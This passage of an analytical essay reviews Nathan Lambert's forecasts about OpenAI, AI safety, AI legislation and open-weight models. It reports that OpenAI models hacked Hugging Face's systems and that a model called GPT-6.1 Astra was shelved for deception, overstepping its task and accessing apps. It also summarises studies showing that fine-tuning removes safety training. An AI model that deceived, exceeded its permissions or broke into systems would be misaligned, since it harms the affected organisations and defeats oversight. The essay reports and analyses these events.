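Events in 2026 tested the other half of the argument, that labs would become less careful. That summer, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Lambert's former employer, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its testing environments better. It also delayed its next model, Astra, by several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings at the time. Anthropic had just insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough.

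On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

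A simple version of Lambert's argument would not predict this from a company about to seek public investors. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The company also had business reasons to be cautious so soon after its models had hacked another firm. Lambert may have been right that labs must look normal to investors but wrong about what that requires, since after a serious accident it may require more safety work. The episode is weak evidence about the nonprofit's power, because the public explanation came from Jain, who works for the company, rather than from Kolter's committee.

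His forecast about Anthropic has had mixed results so far. The company was preparing to go public rather than sell itself to a technology giant, but its internal tensions have begun to show. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation alone is far less turmoil than OpenAI had in 2023 and 2024.

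### Stay or leave

Lambert wrote in Interconnects, "I don't see the diminishing of AI Safety as a net good," and he called the movement's approach and culture "central to the beneficial rollout" of modern AI. He wanted its researchers to stop leaving large labs to found new ones.

One reason was that large language models build on years of earlier work, so each new lab takes longer to catch up than the one before. The other was that he thought making ChatGPT or Gemini somewhat safer would do more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody used. He had seen a similar choice at Hugging Face, between its values and working where most people would use AI. He suggested, "unironically", that researchers who could not accept the status quo at their lab might do best to join Google. He admitted that staying was emotionally hard, because they would have to accept that they mattered less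 than before.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the capital argument. If the need for money determines what labs do regardless of what their staff believe, safety researchers who stay may change very little. Lambert's best answer is that a small improvement to a product that hundreds of millions of people use could still be worth more than a large one elsewhere, though this depends on whether staff can win even small improvements.

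Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026. By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to a Digital Market Reports article that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

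The cancelled model is some evidence for Lambert's view, because people had to be inside the company to run the safety tests that stopped its release. Robinson's resignation counts against it, since he had a senior safety job and still decided it wasn't worth staying. Neither case shows what would happen if many safety staff left at once. Lambert has since launched a new lab, Trillium Labs, but his advice was for people trying to make the most widely used AI safer.

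### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Lambert treated SB 1047, the California bill on advanced AI models, as a "litmus test" of whether people in power would accept the movement's ideas. He listed three: that developers must test models before release, that scale is the main factor in AI development, and that access should be limited, which concentrates power. The version that reached Governor Newsom was further from these ideas than the original bill, but Lambert thought that passing it would still have been "a moderate embrace" of AI Safety.

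He agreed with two of Newsom's published reasons for the veto. The bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Lambert wanted to understand how people used models, especially new ones like o1, before the law set rules for training them. But he suspected that the real reasons were "messy political" ones, such as opposition from former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. If so, the veto was a poor test of the movement's ideas, since the bill had passed the state legislature by a large margin.

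The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had supported the bill, read the same events differently. In *Sad times for AI safety*, he called Newsom's explanation for the veto disingenuous and connected the veto to the 2023 crisis. With most of OpenAI's founders gone and nonprofit control apparently about to end, he wrote, it looked to many people as if the old board had been "100% vindicated" in fearing that Altman would abandon the mission. He thought it a shame that the directors had not explained their concerns clearly at the time.

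Lambert never claimed that OpenAI's later plan to restructure proved the board right, and there is reason to be cautious about that conclusion. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, which the plan does not settle. If the firing helped cause the restructuring, the restructuring is also poor evidence that the firing was justified.

Lambert correctly predicted that the next serious attempt at regulation would have "a different flavor". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York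 RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws rely mainly on disclosure and outside checks, so they address Lambert's complaint about taking companies at their word more than they impose the limits on access he had associated with AI Safety. But the New York and Illinois laws still single out large developers, whereas he wanted rules based on how people use the models. Three large states had passed laws on frontier AI within two years of the veto, so the movement's concerns had more political support than the failure of SB 1047 suggested.

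## What he thought it meant for open research

In the title of his first post, Lambert called the crisis an "opportunity for the rest of us", meaning people who wanted AI development to be more open. He wrote in Interconnects that OpenAI had shaped which AI futures were taken seriously by governments, rich individuals and ordinary developers, and he found the extent of this "narrative control" astounding. Altman had become the public face of AI, appearing before Congress and abroad. Through him, OpenAI had promoted its view of AI safety and defended its closed approach to research. Lambert thought a threat to Altman's position put that whole narrative at risk.

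He thought OpenAI deserved its success, and he found policy papers such as *Frontier AI Regulation* compelling, but he complained that hardly anyone had answered them. Several people had asked him to write papers that would give policymakers at least one other view. He believed openness can produce transparency, inclusion and eventually accountability, though he did not explain how. He called the crisis "a total softball" for people who agreed with him, but admitted that they were busier fighting back than telling a coherent story, "myself included".

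OpenAI kept its influence after Altman's return. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes OpenAI and its main rival warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, and points out that closed labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. In June 2026, Lambert and Xu published an op-ed, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, on their own newsletters after many outlets had turned it down. Lambert also prepared testimony for Congress, and published an expanded version in Interconnects that September.

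### The argument for outside checks

Lambert's "trust me bro" argument, that outsiders should not have to take a company's word on safety, applies even if everyone at the company is honest. In RLHF, his own field, he thought OpenAI was exploiting a recipe that worked but had no theory behind it, and solving problems by adding computing power, even if the company looked like the master of RLHF from the outside. A company in that position can't fully vouch for its own product, so he wanted outsiders to verify its claims and take part in the work.

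Lambert feared that a complaint about boardroom politics would replace this argument, but the two call for different remedies. A company can replace bad directors with better ones, and OpenAI replaced most of its board within days. New directors would still face the same problem if it comes from commercial incentives and shared blind spots.

Some advocates of openness were already presenting it as the solution to corporate incompetence. Lambert expected them to fail in the same way, because "stupidity and ego" can defeat almost any technical approach to safety. He wrote that open infrastructure was different but not immune to these problems. He didn't explain the difference, but presumably when an open project goes wrong, outsiders can find the fault and continue the work from their own copies.

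The best later evidence for his argument is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI took a week to discover what its own models had done.

### The fine-tuning objection

A commenter on the post did not see how any of this justified releasing a model's weights. Outsiders can audit a model without everyone having a copy, and the commenter thought OpenAI was already arranging such audits. Releasing the weights also adds a danger, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of new examples) to remove its safe behaviour. The commenter concluded that anyone who worries about AI risk at all should be "strictly more worried" about open source.

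Lambert showed that companies need outside checks, but a private auditor could in principle provide them. To justify open weights, he needed a further claim, perhaps that an auditor the company chooses is not independent enough, or that thousands of outsiders find more faults than a few. He did not make one in the post, though he wrote there that he wanted an ecosystem "more open than we are now", which better audits might partly achieve.

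About a month before the crisis, he had accepted the reader's premise in an Interconnects post on fine-tuning, *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*. Researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech and elsewhere had shown that a very small amount of extra training could remove nearly all the content filters from the chat version of Llama 2. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept private but which customers could fine-tune through a paid interface. Even harmless training data weakened the filters slightly. A Stanford HAI policy brief on these experiments (2024) adds that the altered models also complied with kinds of harmful request absent from the new training examples. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint and had not taught the models anything new.

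Lambert explained that developers add safety training at the end, using thousands of times less computing power than they use to train the underlying model. He expected that other people could undo it as long as this remained true. He concluded that safety filters in open weights protect the releasing company from blame but do little to prevent misuse. He no longer cared whether open models had them, and wrote, "Yes, still release the parameters."

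He then argued that OpenAI had the harder liability problem. If someone strips the filters from a Llama model and runs the result, Meta has neither approved the new version nor supplied the computers, so Lambert thought Meta should no longer be liable. But OpenAI trains the altered model and serves every answer it gives when a customer does the same thing through its interface. In his post on the crisis, he listed this problem among the points that advocates of openness should make.

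This is a good reply to anyone who thinks private weights are enough. The weakness it relies on has also persisted. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning safety had not improved in more than a year, although models had become far more capable. The reply is less convincing as a defence of releasing weights. OpenAI can screen the examples that customers upload, turn customers away and withdraw an altered model, but Meta can't recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it. If nobody is liable for a dangerous model, that may suit Meta without making the model less dangerous.

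Much of Lambert's confidence in 2023 rested on the view that the models were too weak to do serious harm, which has become harder to defend. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lambert criticized the alarm that followed, but conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight model of that strength was a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares, which were about more hypothetical risks.

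By early October he was more confident. He judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the level of Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, with little visible effect. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". A rush of newly disclosed software vulnerabilities, which people called Black October, followed. At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

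He still argued, reasonably, that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would also have to put such a site online and get people to visit it. Many disclosures of flaws also come from defenders, and Lambert took the reports of overworked security teams as a sign of "the system working".

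Other critics have since sharpened the reader's objection. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that nearly all the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors don't have the model weights. In September 2026, a commenter on Interconnects responded to Lambert's claim that the biggest short-term risk could be labs that had not secured their own systems. The commenter argued that this was a reason to fear powerful open-weight models, because the people running them would face no security requirements.

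That reply shows a limit of the "trust me bro" argument. If careful companies make mistakes, careless users of the same technology will probably make more. Lambert's stronger case for openness today is that a ban would not work. He argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and release them, and Americans would use them with less oversight than before. This shows that one country can't keep open models out, but not that they are safe.

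### How his forecasts turned out

Lambert's forecasts in November 2023 mostly assumed that the crisis would slow OpenAI down. In one place he made this a condition, writing of what would follow "if OpenAI is actually meaningfully decelerated", but elsewhere he treated the slowdown as a fact. Altman returned within days and the mass resignation never happened. The newsletter Latent Space had published a similar analysis, *The End of OpenAI Hegemony*, which now opens with a note saying that "OpenAI is so back" and that most of the analysis is therefore invalid, though the post stays up for historical interest. Lambert's post carries no such note. Several of his forecasts needed one, but his case for outside checks did not, because it never depended on who ran OpenAI.

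He expected a loss of staff to have "a meaningful impact" on OpenAI's ability to train models. Many senior people did leave, but gradually, over the following year. *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay prompted by Sutskever's departure, explains why the damage might take years to appear. It attributes OpenAI's early lead to the research taste of a few people, who could pick the right idea before others had proved it. Most of them had left. A rich company can keep enlarging a proven kind of model without them, so OpenAI could look successful until it missed the next big idea.

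So far the evidence is mostly against a serious decline. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, four months after Sutskever left, although work on it had begun while he was there. Its later models had a mixed reception. Interconnects questioned in the headline of its February 2025 review whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and in August it described GPT-5 as overpromised but "still phenomenal". In October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) still placed OpenAI in the top tier of labs with Anthropic, above Google and xAI, but put Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks. Anthropic's rise is what one would expect if OpenAI had lost important people, but a well-funded rival could have caught up anyway.

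Lambert also wrote that there was "no timeline" in which the crisis put OpenAI further ahead in the short term. This prediction was fairly accurate, as OpenAI's rivals caught up considerably in 2024 and many people came to prefer Anthropic's models. But the crisis may have had little to do with that. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, so its rivals had more than a year to catch up before the crisis.

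Lambert's worst forecast was that the race between labs would ease. He thought competition had led companies to stop publishing their research, so a slower race would help openness as well as safety. He also thought it would help Anthropic. The company had reasoned that it was not racing because it would never overtake OpenAI. Lambert considered this "fairly nonsensical", since a lab that did not keep up would become irrelevant. If OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic could stop worrying about keeping up. Instead, the race intensified. In August 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, described an "extremely competitive market" in which companies had to keep growing so they could keep scaling. He had, however, said in 2023 that the industry as a whole would not slow down.

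Finally, he argued that the slowdown showed that governments did not need to commit to AI safety rules immediately. This was advice more than a prediction, and the European Union didn't follow it. On 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which included duties for developers of general-purpose models and lighter ones for most open-source models. Those duties began to apply only in August 2025, which gave companies time to prepare.

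Lambert wanted a delay to give people with other views time to make their case. They got time in the United States, where Congress passed no comparable law, but it is doubtful that this helped open models. By his own account, an open-weight model matched Mythos about four months after Anthropic announced it, and few legislatures work that fast. He warned in April 2026 that such shocks could lead to burdensome regulation. In *6 months to live for open models*, published that July, Lambert (2026) called the prospect of US government action the most serious test yet for open-source AI and complained that officials were trying out new forms of regulation with minimal oversight. Rules that governments rush out after a scare may well treat open models more harshly than rules written in 2024 would have.

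### Open models in late 2026

In the week of the crisis, Lambert also worried about the gap between closed and open models in one area, the use of AI models to score and label training data. He had heard a rumour that at least one big company was building such a dataset on the scale of those used for a model's initial training, which open developers could hardly afford to match. He expected this data to matter most in reasoning, but the gap there closed quickly. Four months after OpenAI launched o1, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which it had trained without step-by-step scores, and Lambert greeted it as a true replication.

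Across AI as a whole, open models have trailed closed ones by a fairly constant margin. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published in February 2026, Lambert (2026) estimated that they were about six months behind the best closed models and thought a lag of six to nine months most likely in the future. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap in index scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lambert was surprised that the lag was not growing, given how much more the leading American labs spend on computing and research.

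Lambert doubts that these figures capture the whole difference. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have matched. They do well on established benchmarks, which developers can aim for, but closed models tend to be better at handling new problems as a user brings them. Closed labs can also learn from people who use their coding tools at work, which Lambert calls the first clear technical area they could dominate. He still expects American closed labs to pull ahead.

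The leading open models also come from different places now. In 2023 the most important was Meta's Llama 2, but by early October 2026, according to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. Meta then released Muse Spark Open, and he judged that this and a model announced by the start-up Reflection had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. In Lambert (2026), *Podcast #21*, he gave approximate scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks: 38 for Ergo, the low 40s for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and perhaps the low 30s for GLM-5.3.

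OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Departures from OpenAI also helped open models in a way Lambert had not predicted. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI for two days during the crisis, later left to found Thinking Machines, whose Inkling 2 Small was the best American open-weight model until Ergo came out.

Lambert attributes much of the demand for open models to customers who want to control their own AI. He expects governments and companies to consider a single for-profit supplier unreliable and to see open models as a "different governance paradigm". OpenAI's customers saw this risk early, in November 2023, when the company nearly lost its whole staff over a weekend.

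But many of the new models are less open than the word suggests. Under Muse Spark Open's licence, companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Users must accept a list of permitted uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, and he lists Muse, Kimi and GLM as open-weight only. Outsiders can test how a model behaves with just its weights, but they also need the data and code to check the developer's account of how it was built.
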